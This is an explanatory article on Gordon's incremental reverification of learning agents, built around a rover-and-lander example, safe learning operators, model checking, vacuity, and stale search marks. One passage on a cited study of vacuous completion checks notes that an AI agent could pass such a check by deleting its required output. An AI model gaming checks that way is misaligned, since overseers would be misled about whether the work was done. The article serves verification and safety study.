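# Incremental reverification of agents after each learning step

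## Verifying an agent before and after it learns

Before deploying an agent, which may be a robot, a program, or several of either working together, engineers can use formal verification to prove mathematically that its behaviour satisfies a property. A property is a precisely stated constraint, such as "these two machines never do these two things at once". When the agent learns, its behaviour changes, but the proof covers only the old behaviour. Full reverification checks the changed agent from scratch. Incremental reverification reuses the earlier proof and checks only what the change could affect.

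Diana Gordon, a researcher at the US Naval Research Laboratory, developed incremental reverification for learning agents. *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Gordon, 2000) starts from Isaac Asimov's First Law of robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human or allow one to come to harm. The law is far too general for a computer to check, so Gordon replaced it with narrow properties that a program can test. Parts of the approach were older. *Well-Behaved Borgs, Bolos, and Berserkers* (Gordon, 1998) had already introduced learning changes that preserve properties, and Sokolsky and Smolka had published an incremental checker for user-edited software in 1994. Their method dealt with a single system, while Gordon's also covered teams of agents, where one member's learning can change what the whole team does.

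### Two rovers and a lander

Gordon's running example is a planetary mission much like Mars Pathfinder, with one more rover. A far rover collects samples and data and hands them to an intermediary rover, which carries them to a lander that transmits data to Earth. The team must follow two rules. The intermediary rover must never deliver while the lander is transmitting, because new data would arrive while older data was still going out. Whenever the far rover delivers, the lander must eventually receive.

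The three machines have very simple plans, but Gordon doubts that most readers could tell by inspection whether the plans, taken together, obey both rules. A program proved that they do. If the lander's transmitter then breaks and the lander adapts by deleting "transmit" from its actions, does the proof still hold?

It does for this change, and we can tell without running the program again. Another change to the same lander is no larger but breaks the first rule within two steps. The results differ because each change has a different effect on the set of things the team can do.

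### What a plan allows

In Gordon's framework, a plan is a finite-state automaton with states that represent subtasks, actions that the agent may take in each state, and transitions that give the next state. The lander's plan has three states and can be written in four lines. Its next state depends on the lander's own action and on what the intermediary rover does at the same moment.

| Lander's state | Lander's action | Next state if the intermediary rover receives | Next state if the intermediary rover delivers |
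|---|---|---|---|
| TRANSMITTING | transmit | RECEIVING | TRANSMITTING |
| TRANSMITTING | pause | PAUSING | TRANSMITTING |
| PAUSING | pause | RECEIVING | TRANSMITTING |
| RECEIVING | receive | TRANSMITTING | RECEIVING |

The plan doesn't specify how the lander chooses between transmitting and pausing when it is in TRANSMITTING. Sensor readings or a rule outside the plan might decide it. This makes the proof stronger, because it must hold for every choice the plan permits. Once all the agents have acted, there is only one possible next state.

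A run is the sequence of states that an agent passes through. If the lander starts in TRANSMITTING and transmits while the intermediary rover receives, it moves to RECEIVING. If it then receives while that rover receives again, it returns to TRANSMITTING. The language of a plan S, written L(S), is the set of all action sequences that runs starting in an initial state can produce. Each sequence is infinite because these agents keep reacting to their surroundings with no built-in end. A plan S satisfies a property P, written S ⊨ P, when every sequence in L(S) satisfies P, including sequences the agent would rarely follow.

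This explains the case of the broken transmitter. Deleting the lander's transmit action removes the top line of the table and gives the team no new sequences of actions. If all the old sequences obeyed the two rules, the remaining ones do too.

### The product plan

Both rules concern the team, so neither can be settled from one agent's plan. The checker first combines the individual plans into a product plan, the single automaton that describes the agents running together. A state of the product plan is a combination of states, one per agent. A joint action is likewise a combination of actions, one per agent, and the product plan permits it only where every agent's own plan permits its part. If δ(s, a) is the state that follows s when the team takes joint action a, then for n agents

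δ((s₁, …, sₙ), a) = (δ₁(s₁, a), …, δₙ(sₙ, a)),

and there is no transition at all if any one of the agents has none. For example, take the joint state in which the far rover is COLLECTING, the intermediary rover is RECEIVING and the lander is TRANSMITTING. If the far rover delivers, the intermediary rover receives and the lander transmits, the team moves to (DELIVERING, DELIVERING, RECEIVING).

The number of joint states is the product of the agents' individual state counts. The rovers have two states each and the lander has three, so there are 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 joint states. That is easy to check, but Gordon's larger experiments used three agents with 45 states each, which gives 45³ = 91,125 joint states. With 12 joint actions, the transition table has a little over a million entries. A fourth agent of the same size would bring the number of joint states to over four million. Checking time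 grows exponentially with the number of agents, which is the main reason to avoid verifying from scratch after each small change.

Learning can also affect joint behaviour in ways that are hard to see in advance. In the other change to the lander, it learns to stay in TRANSMITTING, instead of moving to RECEIVING, after it has transmitted while the intermediary rover was receiving. This changes only one entry in the first line of the table. Gordon shows that the team can now reach (DELIVERING, DELIVERING, TRANSMITTING), which takes a single joint action from the start. In that state the intermediary rover can only deliver and the lander can transmit again, so the next step can break the first rule even though neither rover's plan has changed.

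Gordon's example is the AT&T failure of September 1991. According to Gordon, the company put its own generators on New York's local power grid to help with a shortfall. This caused a local overload that cut AT&T's own power, and the failure spread from its regional network to national communications and air traffic control. People made that adaptation by hand, but Gordon worried that automated controllers would make many more like it without anyone checking the effect on the whole system.

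The product plan is a model, so any proof about it depends on the model's assumptions. Gordon assumes that the agents act in step and that each one sees, or hears by radio, every action by another agent that affects its own next state. If a rover misreads what the lander is doing, the team can follow a sequence that the proof doesn't cover, even if no agent has learned anything.

### Never and eventually

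The mission's two rules belong to two classes of property, which Gordon singles out because they turn up so often in verification work. An invariance property requires that something forbidden never happens. Writing I for the intermediary rover and L for the lander, the first rule is

□¬(I-deliver ∧ L-transmit),

where □ means "always", ¬ "not" and ∧ "and". A response property requires that every occurrence of one event, the trigger, is eventually followed by another, the response. With F for the far rover, the second rule is

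□(F-deliver → ◇L-receive),

where the arrow means "if … then" and ◇ means "eventually". For a team, invariance properties mostly keep agents from getting in each other's way at a given moment, and response properties keep their actions in the right order over time.

Because "eventually" sets no deadline, a lander that received the samples after ten thousand steps would satisfy the second rule as well as one that received them at once. Gordon lists the missing deadline as a limitation, along with the lack of any treatment of plans with probabilistic outcomes.

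The two classes also differ in whether a violation can be observed. A sequence that violates an invariance property does so at a particular step, so the finite sequence up to and including that step is enough to show the violation. A response property is violated only by an infinite sequence in which the response never comes. Watching the agents can't reveal such a violation, because however long the lander has gone without receiving, it might still receive later.

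### Model checking

Model checking is the automatic, exhaustive search of a finite model for behaviour that violates a property. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States and Joseph Sifakis in France founded the field independently with papers published in 1981. In their *Turing Lecture*, they explain that when the property fails, a model checker also produces a counterexample, which is an execution that exhibits the fault. For the lander that stays in TRANSMITTING, a counterexample would be the two joint actions that end with a delivery during a transmission.

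For an invariance property, the program runs a simple search of the product plan from every initial state. It checks each joint action possible in the current state and reports an error if the action is forbidden. Otherwise it moves to the next state and, unless it has been there before, repeats the check. The search stops when there are no new states to visit. Only states that the team can reach from an initial state matter, so a learning step that makes a new state reachable can be dangerous even when it adds no new action.

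The program checks response properties by searching for cycles. The product plan has finitely many states, so if the lander can fail to receive forever, there must be a reachable loop that the team can repeat indefinitely with a delivery still unanswered. To find such a loop, the program uses a second, very small automaton that represents violations of the property and stays in a "bad" state for as long as the delivery remains unanswered. The program treats this automaton as one more agent and forms its product with the team's plan. It then searches from the initial states, and whenever it reaches a joint state that contains the bad state, it starts a nested search to see whether that joint state can lead back to itself. If it can, the property fails.

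Nested searches make this slower. In the worst case, an invariance check looks at every entry of the product table once, while the cycle search goes over its own, larger table once and then once more for every bad state. Gordon's program also tracks only the first trigger in each sequence, because its automata are deterministic and a deterministic automaton of the required type cannot represent every violation of a response property. Gordon argues that in the experiments this was equivalent to checking every trigger, because of how the test plans were built and because each re-check followed a single learning step. That argument is reasonable for those experiments, but it would have to be made again for other kinds of plans.

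Other researchers had found ways to shrink such searches, and by 1994 model checkers had handled a system with 10¹²⁰ states. Gordon complained that few of these techniques were fully automatic and none was designed for a system that learning had just changed.

### Two ways for a check to be wrong

A re-check that takes shortcuts can make two kinds of error, which are not equally serious. It can pass an agent that violates the property, which a sound check never does. It can also reject a learning step even though the updated agent satisfies the property. This is a false alarm, and a complete check never raises one.

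Full model checking is both sound and complete because it visits everything the agents could reach. Some of Gordon's faster re-checks are sound but not complete. Soundness is the more important property for a safety guarantee, since a false alarm makes the agent lose a useful adaptation, while an unsound pass invalidates the guarantee. When a complete check rejects a learning step, it has found a real fault that somebody can try to repair. When an incomplete check rejects one, there may be no fault to repair, and Gordon advises dropping that step and trying a different one.

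"Complete" also has a second, unrelated meaning, which Gordon warns readers not to confuse with the first. An automaton is complete if it gives a next state for every action that the other agents might take. The intermediary rover's plan is complete in this sense. The lander can only transmit, receive or pause. When the rover is delivering, it stays in DELIVERING if the lander transmits and goes to RECEIVING if the lander receives or pauses. A complete automaton may still violate any number of properties.

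### The loop

Verification and learning fit together in a cycle:

1. Engineers write the initial plans, or a learning program evolves them in simulation.
2. Before deployment, a model checker verifies the plans, jointly if there are several agents. If a property fails, someone repairs the plans and the checker runs again.
3. The agents go to work. When conditions change, one of them makes a learning step.
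4. The product plan is brought up to date if the agents keep separate plans, and a re-check follows.
5. If the property still holds, the agents carry on with the new plan. If it fails, they go back to the old plan and try another learning step, or they repair the new one.

Gordon assumes that each learning step is small. In the simplest case, it changes one entry in one agent's table. Agents with separate plans take turns learning. The agent with the most computing power, which on this mission would probably be the lander, does the re-checking. Gordon leaves repairing a failed plan and handling a batch of changes to future research.

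Steps 1 and 2 can take as long as they need, but steps 4 and 5 happen in the field after every learning step. Until they finish, the agent has to choose between a plan that no longer suits its situation and one that nobody has proved safe. In Gordon's tests with 45-state agents, re-checking from scratch took an average of between about a fifth of a second and 48 minutes on a workstation of the period, depending on the kind of change and the property. A lander that had to stop for 48 minutes each time it adjusted one table entry could adapt very little. Gordon proposes identifying in advance which changes are safe, such as deleting the transmit action, and using incremental algorithms to re-check the others.

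Every incremental method in this scheme assumes that the property held before the learning step. Each proof therefore depends on the one before it, and if an unsafe change gets through, every later re-check relies on a false premise.

Gordon considers a run-time check that makes the agent refuse forbidden actions as they come up, and grants that it would work for invariance properties. But nobody would then know whether the plan, with an action blocked, was still a good one for the task. Blocking doesn't help with response properties, since there is no single action to block.

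Testing the changed agent is a weaker substitute for the re-check in step 4. *Verification of Adaptive Agentic Controllers through Finite Rule Revision* (Garrone, 2026) applies a similar cycle to controllers made of finite symbolic rules. When a diagnostic detects a failure, the procedure adds, deletes or reprioritizes a rule, then tests the repaired controller in held-out simulations. In a simplified inventory-control problem, one edit repaired a controller whose orders had become volatile after a smoothing rule was removed. No single edit fixed failures caused by a shortage of resources, and the procedure rejected some partial repairs because they broke other limits. Such testing can catch a bad repair, and it suits systems that are too messy to model exhaustively. But it covers only the simulated cases, whereas a model checker covers every sequence that the plan allows.

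All of this depends on identifying what changed. A neural policy, which uses a neural network to compute the agent's action from its observations, has no table of transitions, so there is no altered entry from which to start rechecking. Its behaviour depends on numerical weights acting together, and one training step can change every weight. Reusing an old proof therefore requires finding out how much of it still holds when all the weights may have shifted slightly.

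## Learning steps that need no new check

Each learning step in a finite-state plan edits particular transitions, so the changes are easy to identify. Gordon classified these edits and worked out which kinds can never break a property that held before. After a safe edit, the agent can adopt its new plan immediately, without rechecking it, whether the plan has three states or 91,125. Similarly, an update to a neural policy needs no new check if the weights stay inside a region that an earlier proof covers.

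### The edits

The edits are easiest to picture on a graph of the plan. States are points, an edge is an arrow from one state to another, and the edge's condition is the set of joint actions that take the agent along it. In the lander's plan, the condition on the edge from TRANSMITTING to RECEIVING is that the lander transmits while the intermediary rover receives. TRANSMITTING also has an edge back to itself, which the lander follows whenever the intermediary rover delivers, whether the lander transmits or pauses.

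Gordon starts from four basic edits:

- deleting an edge
- narrowing a condition, which takes some joint actions off an edge but leaves others on it
- adding an edge where there was none
- widening a condition, which puts more joint actions on an existing edge

Taking a joint action off an edge can leave the agent with no next state when that action occurs. A learner can avoid this with a two-step move, which takes a condition off one edge and puts it on another edge out of the same state. The condition can go to an existing edge, a new edge to another state, or an edge back to the same state. Gordon calls this last option "stay" and considers it especially useful. For instance, an intermediary rover stuck at the lander could use it to make a temporary plan that keeps the rover in DELIVERING.

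An agent can also add an action to a state or delete one from it. This may take several basic edits, because the same action can appear on several edges. Gordon leaves out edits that add or remove states, because a state affects a property only through the edges attached to it.

In Gordon's terms, an edit is a "safe machine learning operator" for a property if it can never make that property fail. If o(S) is the plan that results from applying edit o to plan S, the requirement is that, for every plan S,

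if S ⊨ P, then o(S) ⊨ P.

This guarantee covers every edit of a given kind. An edit of any other kind may still be harmless in a particular plan, but the agent has to check.

### Deleting and narrowing

Let S be the plan before a deletion or a narrowing, and S′ the plan after it. Take any action sequence in L(S′). It comes from a run that starts in an initial state and at each step follows an edge of S′ whose condition includes the action taken. Each of those edges is also in S, with the same condition or a wider one. The same run is therefore possible in S, and the sequence belongs to L(S). This gives

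L(S′) ⊆ L(S).

If S satisfied P, then every sequence in L(S) satisfies P. L(S′) is a subset of L(S), so S′ satisfies P too. Gordon's Theorem 1 establishes this inclusion for edges and Theorem 2 for conditions. The argument holds for any P that is a requirement on each sequence, including response properties and invariance properties. It also holds for any number of such edits in a row, because a subset of a subset of L(S) is still a subset of L(S).

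Adding and widening, by contrast, can introduce new sequences, which the old proof doesn't cover. If the agent can reach a new edge that has the forbidden action on it, an invariance property fails immediately.

Deleting an edge cannot break a response property that the old plan satisfied. To break it, the team would need a way to carry on forever after the trigger without a response. That way would use only edges that were there before the deletion, so the old plan would already have allowed it and would have failed its own check. This holds even if the deleted edge lay on the path from the far rover's delivery to the lander's receiving, because the sequences that needed that edge disappear entirely, including the trigger.

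This answer doesn't cover the case where the team can't continue. If the deleted edge was the only one out of a state, the agent can reach that state after the trigger and stop there. Such a run is finite, so it isn't in the language and doesn't count as a violation under the theorem. The usual definitions in the field also leave out this case. For example, *Causality for General LTL-definable Properties* (2019) interprets linear temporal logic, the logic Gordon uses to write properties, only over systems without terminal states.

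Gordon rules out dead ends by assuming that the learner keeps every plan complete, so that the agent has a next state whatever the other agents do. The learner can delete an action from a state without breaking this assumption as long as the state has another action left. For example, the lander can give up transmitting in TRANSMITTING because it can still pause there, but it would be stuck if it gave up pausing in PAUSING, where it has no other action.

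Deleting an edge also differs from deleting a rule in a program that uses its rules to choose actions. After Garrone's inventory controller lost its smoothing rule, for example, it kept ordering and could place orders that the rule would have smoothed out. The deletion result doesn't apply there because the controller gained new possible sequences.

### Moving a condition

Removing the condition in a two-step move is harmless, so any danger comes from where it is added. Gordon analyses this in terms of accessibility. A state is accessible if some path leads to it from an initial state, and an action is accessible if it lies on such a path.

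An edit can change accessibility locally, for the states and actions it directly involves, or globally, for states and actions elsewhere in the plan. Widening the condition on an existing edge can make a new action accessible, which is a local change, but it can't make any new state accessible. Adding an edge can cause a global change by making a previously inaccessible part of the plan accessible.

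Suppose a learning step moves a condition z from the edge between v₁ and v₂ to an edge from v₁ to v₃. The move meets Gordon's accessibility condition if, whenever v₁ was accessible before the move, v₃ was too. Moving z to an existing edge meets it because the agent could already go from v₁ to v₃. Moving z to an edge from v₁ back to itself also meets it, because v₃ is then v₁. Moving z to a new edge that leads to another state may not meet it.

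When a move meets the condition, the agent gains no new states. It also gains no new actions, because the moved action was already possible in v₁. An invariance property depends only on which joint actions can occur, regardless of order, so if no forbidden action could occur before the move, none can occur after it. Gordon's Theorem 3 states more generally that a kind of edit is safe for every invariance property if and only if it can never increase accessibility, locally or globally.

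Response properties do depend on order. Gordon shows what can go wrong with a small plan and the property □(a → ◇d), which requires every a to be followed eventually by d. The agent enters STATE2 by action b. There it can repeat action e, or it can take action a, which leads to STATE3 and eventually to d. The property holds. Now a learning step deletes the edge from STATE2 to STATE3 and moves a to the loop at STATE2. The agent can then produce the sequence

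b, a, a, a, …

in which a repeats forever and d never comes. The agent could already take a in STATE2, so every invariance property that held before still holds, but the response property fails.

A learning step can create an endless loop even when another action leads out of it. In a variant of the example, an action f also leads from STATE2 to STATE3, and the learning step moves only a. The agent could leave by taking f, but it doesn't have to, so the plan still allows a to repeat forever.

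Gordon's Theorem 4 generalizes the example. A kind of edit can't be guaranteed safe for response properties if it can introduce a new sequence with an endlessly repeating part. Adding, widening and all the two-step moves can do this.

### When each agent has its own plan

So far, the learning step has edited the same plan that the proof is about. This holds for a single agent, and for a team whose members all run one joint plan and learn by editing it. If each agent keeps its own plan, the proof is about the product plan, and an edit to one agent's plan can become a different kind of edit to the product plan.

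An edge in the product plan carries only the joint actions that all the agents' own edges share. Suppose one agent follows an edge only on joint action d, while its partner follows an edge on b but not on d. The two edges share no joint action, so the product plan has no edge there. If the first agent widens its condition to "d or b", both conditions include b, so widening that agent's edge adds an edge to the product plan and may make new joint states accessible.

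A stay preserves every invariance property in a single agent's plan, but it can break one in the team's plan if other agents move in the same step. The earlier change that kept the lander in TRANSMITTING was a stay in its own plan. However, both rovers moved to DELIVERING in the same step, so the team reached a new joint state that broke an invariance property.

Deleting and narrowing keep their guarantee. The product plan allows exactly the sequences that all the agents' plans allow, so its language is the intersection of theirs. If L(S₁′) ⊆ L(S₁), then

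L(S₁′) ∩ L(S₂) ⊆ L(S₁) ∩ L(S₂),

and the team can do only what it could do before. The agents don't even need to rebuild the product plan.

In the table below, "safe" means the property can't fail if it held before, and "check" means the agent has to re-check it.

| Edit | Invariance property, single or joint plan | Response property, single or joint plan | Either property, separate plans |
|---|---|---|---|
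| Delete an edge | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Narrow a condition | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Delete an action from a state | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Move a condition to an existing edge | Safe | Check | Check |
| Move a condition back to the same state | Safe | Check | Check |
| Move a condition to a new edge to another state | Check | Check | Check |
| Add an edge | Check | Check | Check |
| Widen a condition | Check | Check | Check |
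| Add an action to a state | Check | Check | Check |

A team that mostly needs to protect invariance properties therefore has a reason to keep one joint plan. The agents lose independence, however, because in Gordon's version of this arrangement the agent with the most computing power does all the learning and sends the others copies of the result. Gordon provides incremental algorithms for most of the edits that need a check.

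### The broken transmitter

When the lander with the broken transmitter deletes "transmit", the edge from TRANSMITTING to RECEIVING disappears, because "transmit" was the only lander action on it. The edge back to TRANSMITTING narrows, so the lander now follows it only when it pauses while the intermediary rover delivers. The edge to PAUSING doesn't change. Deleting one edge and narrowing another is safe for both mission rules, even though each agent has its own plan. The lander can still pause in TRANSMITTING, so there is no dead end.

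Gordon takes the example no further, but the plans have an awkward consequence. The intermediary rover starts in RECEIVING, and it goes to DELIVERING when the far rover delivers while the lander is transmitting. It can't have any other way of getting there, or the original plans would have broken one of the rules:

- If it could also go there while the lander was pausing, the team could get into a loop. The lander would pause and enter PAUSING, the rover's delivery would send it back to TRANSMITTING, and it would pause again. The far rover could keep delivering while the lander never received.
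- If it could go there while the lander was receiving, the lander would move to TRANSMITTING in the same step. The rover's delivery could then coincide with a transmission.

Once the lander stops transmitting, the intermediary rover can make at most one more delivery, and only if it was already in DELIVERING. After that it stays in RECEIVING forever. The far rover can keep handing over samples, and the lander keeps pausing twice and receiving once in an endless cycle, but no more samples reach the lander.

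Both rules still hold. There are no transmissions, so no delivery can coincide with one. The lander performs its receive action at every third step, which is all the response rule requires.

### Passing by doing nothing

In verification, a property holds vacuously when it holds only because the situation it was meant for never arises. For example, a system that never issues a request satisfies "every request is eventually acknowledged". *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) treats vacuity as a major practical problem with model checking, since a successful run doesn't guarantee that the system meets the intended requirement. Deletions make vacuity more likely, because each one can remove some of the behaviour the property was meant to cover.

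A learner can delete so much that the plan allows no infinite sequence. The plan's language is then empty, so it satisfies every property, including properties that contradict each other. Gordon says the learner needs to check for this, but leaves an efficient method to later work. A basic test is to look for a cycle that the agent can reach from an initial state. An agent that can only pause forever would pass, so passing gives little assurance that the plan is still useful.

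A more informative test is to replace part of the property with "true" or "false", whichever makes the property stricter, and run the model checker again. If the stricter version also passes, the replaced part made no difference to the result. In the mission's invariance rule, replacing "the intermediary rover delivers" with "true" gives □¬L-transmit, which means the lander never transmits. The original plans fail this version and the edited plans pass it, so the rule has become vacuous.

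The same test shows that the response rule did not, even from the start, test whether samples arrived. Replacing its trigger with "true" gives □◇L-receive, which means that the lander receives infinitely often. The edited plans satisfy this, but so did the original ones, because the lander performs its receive action at least every third step even if the far rover never delivers.

These tests take time. *LASA* (2025), a paper on verifying chip designs, bounds the time needed to check vacuity at roughly the time for an ordinary check multiplied by the length of the property. An agent that ran such a test after every deletion would lose much of the time the guarantee saves. It would make more sense to test after a batch of deletions, or when the agent has time to spare.

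Vacuous checks can go unnoticed even in careful work. In Gordon's experiments, response properties held before learning because the plans contained no triggers. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) examined the checks that decide whether an AI agent has finished its task. They found 47 vacuous checks in their own catalogue, in code that had shipped and passed review. An agent could pass such a check by deleting what it was supposed to produce. One check for invented legal citations missed an invented one because it searched only for patterns taken from its list of real citations.

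### Options that must stay open

The lander's edit also removed the guarantee that a delivery by the intermediary rover would always remain possible, which Gordon's properties can't express. Even in the original plans, a delivery was never certain, because the lander might choose to pause every time and never transmit.

A requirement that a rover can always return home is of the same type. It concerns the choices open to the rover at each point, whether or not the rover ever takes them. *Incompleteness of States w.r.t. Traces in Model Checking* distinguishes linear-time languages, which describe individual sequences, from branching-time languages, which describe how possible futures branch. The most common examples are linear temporal logic (LTL) and computation tree logic (CTL), respectively. Each can express some properties that the other can't.

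The deletion result implies that no property of sequences can capture the ability to return home. If some property P did, a plan that always leaves the rover a way home would satisfy P. If we then delete the edges that lead home but leave the rover other things to do, the new plan also satisfies P by the deletion result, yet the rover can no longer return.

Gordon's summary describes deletion as safe for any property "expressible in temporal logic". That is too broad, because the proof's definitions assume linear temporal logic. A linear-time property that held for the old plan also holds for the new one if all the new plan's sequences are among the old ones. *Model-Checking of Linear-Time Properties in Multi-Valued Systems* (2012) explains that the corresponding comparisons for branching-time properties are simulation and bisimulation, which match the two systems state by state. Bisimulation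 requires each system to match every step the other can take, so a deletion can easily break the match.

An agent that deletes edges therefore needs a separate check for any option it has to keep. For example, a search can confirm that the rover still has a path home from every state it can reach. On the lander mission, a similar search for a possible delivery would have ruled out deleting "transmit". The repair would probably belong in the intermediary rover's plan, where the move to DELIVERING depends on a transmission that can no longer happen.

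## Re-checking a finite-state plan from the point of change

An agent that adds an edge, widens a condition or moves a condition to a new edge has to recheck its plan before acting on it. Gordon's incremental algorithms reuse the table of the product plan and the "visited" marks on the joint states that the search reached, both of which the previous check left in memory. They assume that the property held before the learning step, so they look only for faults that the step could have introduced.

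### Patching the product plan

When the agents keep separate plans, the checker must first update the product table. In Gordon's implementation, each agent's plan is a table with a row for each of its states and a column for each joint action, and a learning step changes one entry. Each entry in the product table combines one entry from each agent's table, all for the same joint action. If an agent changes its next state for state v and joint action a, the only product entries that can change are those where that agent is in v and the team takes a, so the algorithm recomputes only these.

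In Gordon's experiments with three 45-state agents, the product table has 1,093,500 entries. The edit applies to one state of one agent and one joint action. The other two agents can be in any of 45² = 2,025 combinations of states, so the algorithm recomputes 2,025 entries, or one in 540. This number still grows exponentially with the number of agents, and a fourth 45-state agent would raise it to 91,125.

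The patched table is identical to the one a complete rebuild would produce, so patching can't cause a false pass or a false alarm. For a response property, the full table and the patch both grow in proportion to the number of states in the automaton that represents violations.

### Restarting the search

A full search of the patched table would give the right answer but mostly repeat old work. An edit to state v matters only if the team can reach a joint state that contains v, so the incremental search starts only from joint states that contain v and are already marked. From each of these, it follows only the edited action, because the previous check covered the others.

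For an invariance property, the search reports an error if the edited action is forbidden. If the action leads to a marked state, the search stops following that path. If the action leads to an unmarked state, the search marks that state, examines every action there and continues until it finds no more unmarked states.

The previous check established that no forbidden action is possible in a marked state and that every action from a marked state leads to a marked state. The initial states are marked, so the team can never do anything forbidden. An edit can break either property only through the entries it changes, so it is sound for the search to start with those entries. If one of them leads to an unmarked state, the search marks more states until both properties hold again.

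The search is also complete for invariance properties, as long as the team can reach every marked state. In that case, any forbidden action it finds is one the team could take. It also finds every new violation, which matters for repairing the plan.

### The lander that keeps transmitting

The unsafe edit described earlier keeps the lander in TRANSMITTING after it transmits while the intermediary rover receives. In a table with one column per joint action, this edit covers two entries, because the far rover may be collecting or delivering. The example here changes the entry where the far rover delivers, so that the lander's next state is TRANSMITTING instead of RECEIVING.

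The rovers' product table has 12 × 12 = 144 entries. Four joint states contain TRANSMITTING, so the patch recomputes four entries. In two of these, the intermediary rover is in DELIVERING, where it can't receive, so there is still no transition. The other two belong to (COLLECTING, RECEIVING, TRANSMITTING), which is an initial state, and (DELIVERING, RECEIVING, TRANSMITTING). Both states used to lead to (DELIVERING, DELIVERING, RECEIVING) and now lead to (DELIVERING, DELIVERING, TRANSMITTING).

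The original search reached both of these states, so the new search starts from them. The edited action isn't forbidden, since the intermediary rover is receiving. But it leads to an unmarked state, so the search examines every action there. The intermediary rover can only deliver and the lander can transmit, which breaks the first rule. The search finds this violation after examining two joint states. If it continues looking for faults, it reaches (COLLECTING, DELIVERING, TRANSMITTING), where the same clash can occur whether the far rover collects or delivers.

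If only the other entry changes, the one for when the far rover collects, the team goes from the initial state to (DELIVERING, RECEIVING, TRANSMITTING) instead of (DELIVERING, RECEIVING, RECEIVING). The original search already visited this new destination, so the new search finds only marked states and the edit passes. The lander can keep this half of what it learned without breaking the first rule.

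### Loops that an edit closes

A search for violations of a response property can't stop at marked states. Suppose a new edge leads from one marked state to another, and old edges lead back. Every state on this loop is marked, but the loop is new, and the team might go round it forever without responding. Gordon's algorithm therefore uses the old marks to choose its starting points, then erases them all and repeats the nested search for bad loops on every state reachable from the edit.

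This search is sound for response properties. If the new plan can violate the property, some run ends in a loop where the trigger stays unanswered. The old plan had no such run, so this one must use the edited transition, either on the way to the loop or inside it. The run first takes that transition from a state that the old plan could reach, and that state is one of the starting points. The search covers everything reachable from those points, and its nested search also finds any bad loop that passes through them.

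Gordon's program checks a version of the property that concerns only the first trigger in each sequence, and the restarted search isn't complete for that version. A search that begins in the middle of a run has no information about whether the first trigger has already occurred, so it can treat a later trigger as the first and reject a plan that satisfies this version. Gordon considers this useful because, in the experiments, such a rejection would have revealed a real violation of the full rule, which covers every trigger. No such rejections occurred.

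The missing history is a more serious problem for properties that look backwards in time, and Gordon doesn't claim soundness for those. For example, a rule might allow the lander to transmit only if it has received at some earlier point. An edit might open a shortcut that skips the receiving, so whether a later transmission is allowed depends on how the team got there. Assuming that the lander has already received, as it had on every old route, can let an unsafe plan pass, while assuming that it hasn't will lead to safe plans being rejected. One solution is to add a small automaton that records whether the lander has received yet, and to keep marks for the combined states. The rule then becomes an invariance property that forbids transmitting in any combined state where the lander has not yet received.

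In the worst case, a restarted search takes as long as a full one. An edit can let the team reach a large part of the plan that it couldn't reach before, and the checker has to search all of that part because the old proof doesn't cover it. For invariance properties, this is the only way a re-check can become so slow. As long as the edits pass and the marks stay in place, the search examines each newly reached state in full only once, so the slowdown can't recur with every edit. For response properties, a re-check can be slow even when the edit makes no new state reachable, because if the edited state lies on a loop that runs through most of the plan, nearly every state is downstream of it.

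A better algorithm wouldn't remove this worst case entirely. In *Incremental Model Checking in the Modal Mu-Calculus* (1994), Sokolsky and Smolka proved that for algorithms that keep no global information between updates, the time for an incremental re-check can't in general be bounded by the size of the change alone. They did this by showing that a re-check is at least as hard as tracking which points in a changing graph can be reached from a given starting point.

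### Quick tests for a widened condition

If a learning step only widens the condition on an existing edge, the checker may not need to search. This applies to a single agent's plan or a joint plan, but not to separate plans, because widening a condition in one of them can add an edge to the product plan.

For an invariance property, the test passes the edit if the state where the edge begins has no mark, or if none of the added actions is forbidden. Widening makes no new state reachable, so only the added actions could violate the property. The test is also complete when the marks are accurate, since the agent can take a forbidden action added to a state it can reach. With 12 joint actions, the test needs at most 144 comparisons, however many states the plan has.

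The test for a response property has two conditions:

- None of the added actions is a trigger.
- If every action already on the edge is a response, every added action is a response too.

To see why this is sound, suppose the edge already carries an action b that isn't a response. Replacing each added action on this edge with b turns any run of the new plan into a run of the old plan, because both actions lead to the same state. Every trigger in the old plan's run gets a response. None of those responses is b, so they all occur in the new run too, which has no extra triggers. If every action on the edge is a response, this argument fails, because an earlier trigger may depend on this edge for its response. The added actions must then be responses too.

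The same test works when a learning step moves a condition to an existing edge. Because a is a trigger, the test rejects the earlier edit that moved a to the loop at STATE2 and broke the property □(a → ◇d).

The test isn't complete. Suppose the same property holds and a learning step widens an edge's condition from d to "d or c". The only old action is a response and c isn't, so the test rejects the edit. But the edit is harmless if a never occurs before this edge, or if d always follows later. In Gordon's experiments with 45-state agents, half of the test's results were false alarms. Gordon suggests running a full search of the patched plan whenever the quick test rejects an edit. This removes the false alarms and allows edits that add triggers, and edits that pass the quick test are still just as fast to check.

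### Marks left over from earlier edits

An agent can delete an edge without a re-check, but the marks then go out of date, since some marked states may no longer be reachable. Gordon doesn't discuss what happens to the marks over several edits, and each timed test applied a single edit to a plan that had just passed a full check.

For invariance properties, these stale marks don't make the check unsound. A deletion may leave the marked region larger than it needs to be, but it can't add a forbidden action to the region or open a way out of it. The check also stays sound if the agents skip the patch after a deletion, as Gordon allows. The stored product table then contains some transitions that no longer exist, so later searches also cover behavior that the team can no longer produce.

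However, stale marks can cause false alarms. After the lander with the broken transmitter deletes "transmit", the intermediary rover can't return to DELIVERING once it leaves, but the joint state (DELIVERING, DELIVERING, RECEIVING) still has its mark. Suppose the lander later learns to use a backup transmitter in RECEIVING, but only when both rovers are delivering. The check finds a forbidden combination at that joint state and rejects the edit, even though the team can no longer reach that state.

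Stale marks can also waste time, because the search may start from states that the team can't reach. But they save time if a later edit reconnects an old part of the plan, because the checker has examined every risky edit to the marked states in the meantime and doesn't need to search that part again.

If an agent clears out the stale marks with a new full search, that search has to start from the team's current joint state as well as from the initial states. If the lander deletes "transmit" while the team is in (DELIVERING, DELIVERING, RECEIVING), the team could no longer reach that state from the start of the mission under the new plan, but it is already there. A search from the initial states alone would miss this state, although the old marks cover it.

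Missing marks are much more dangerous than stale ones, because the checker never starts from an unmarked state. Gordon's search for response violations erases all marks, then marks only the states it visits. If the next re-check uses those marks to choose its starting points, it can miss reachable states upstream of the previous edit. Gordon's pseudocode, read literally, allows this.

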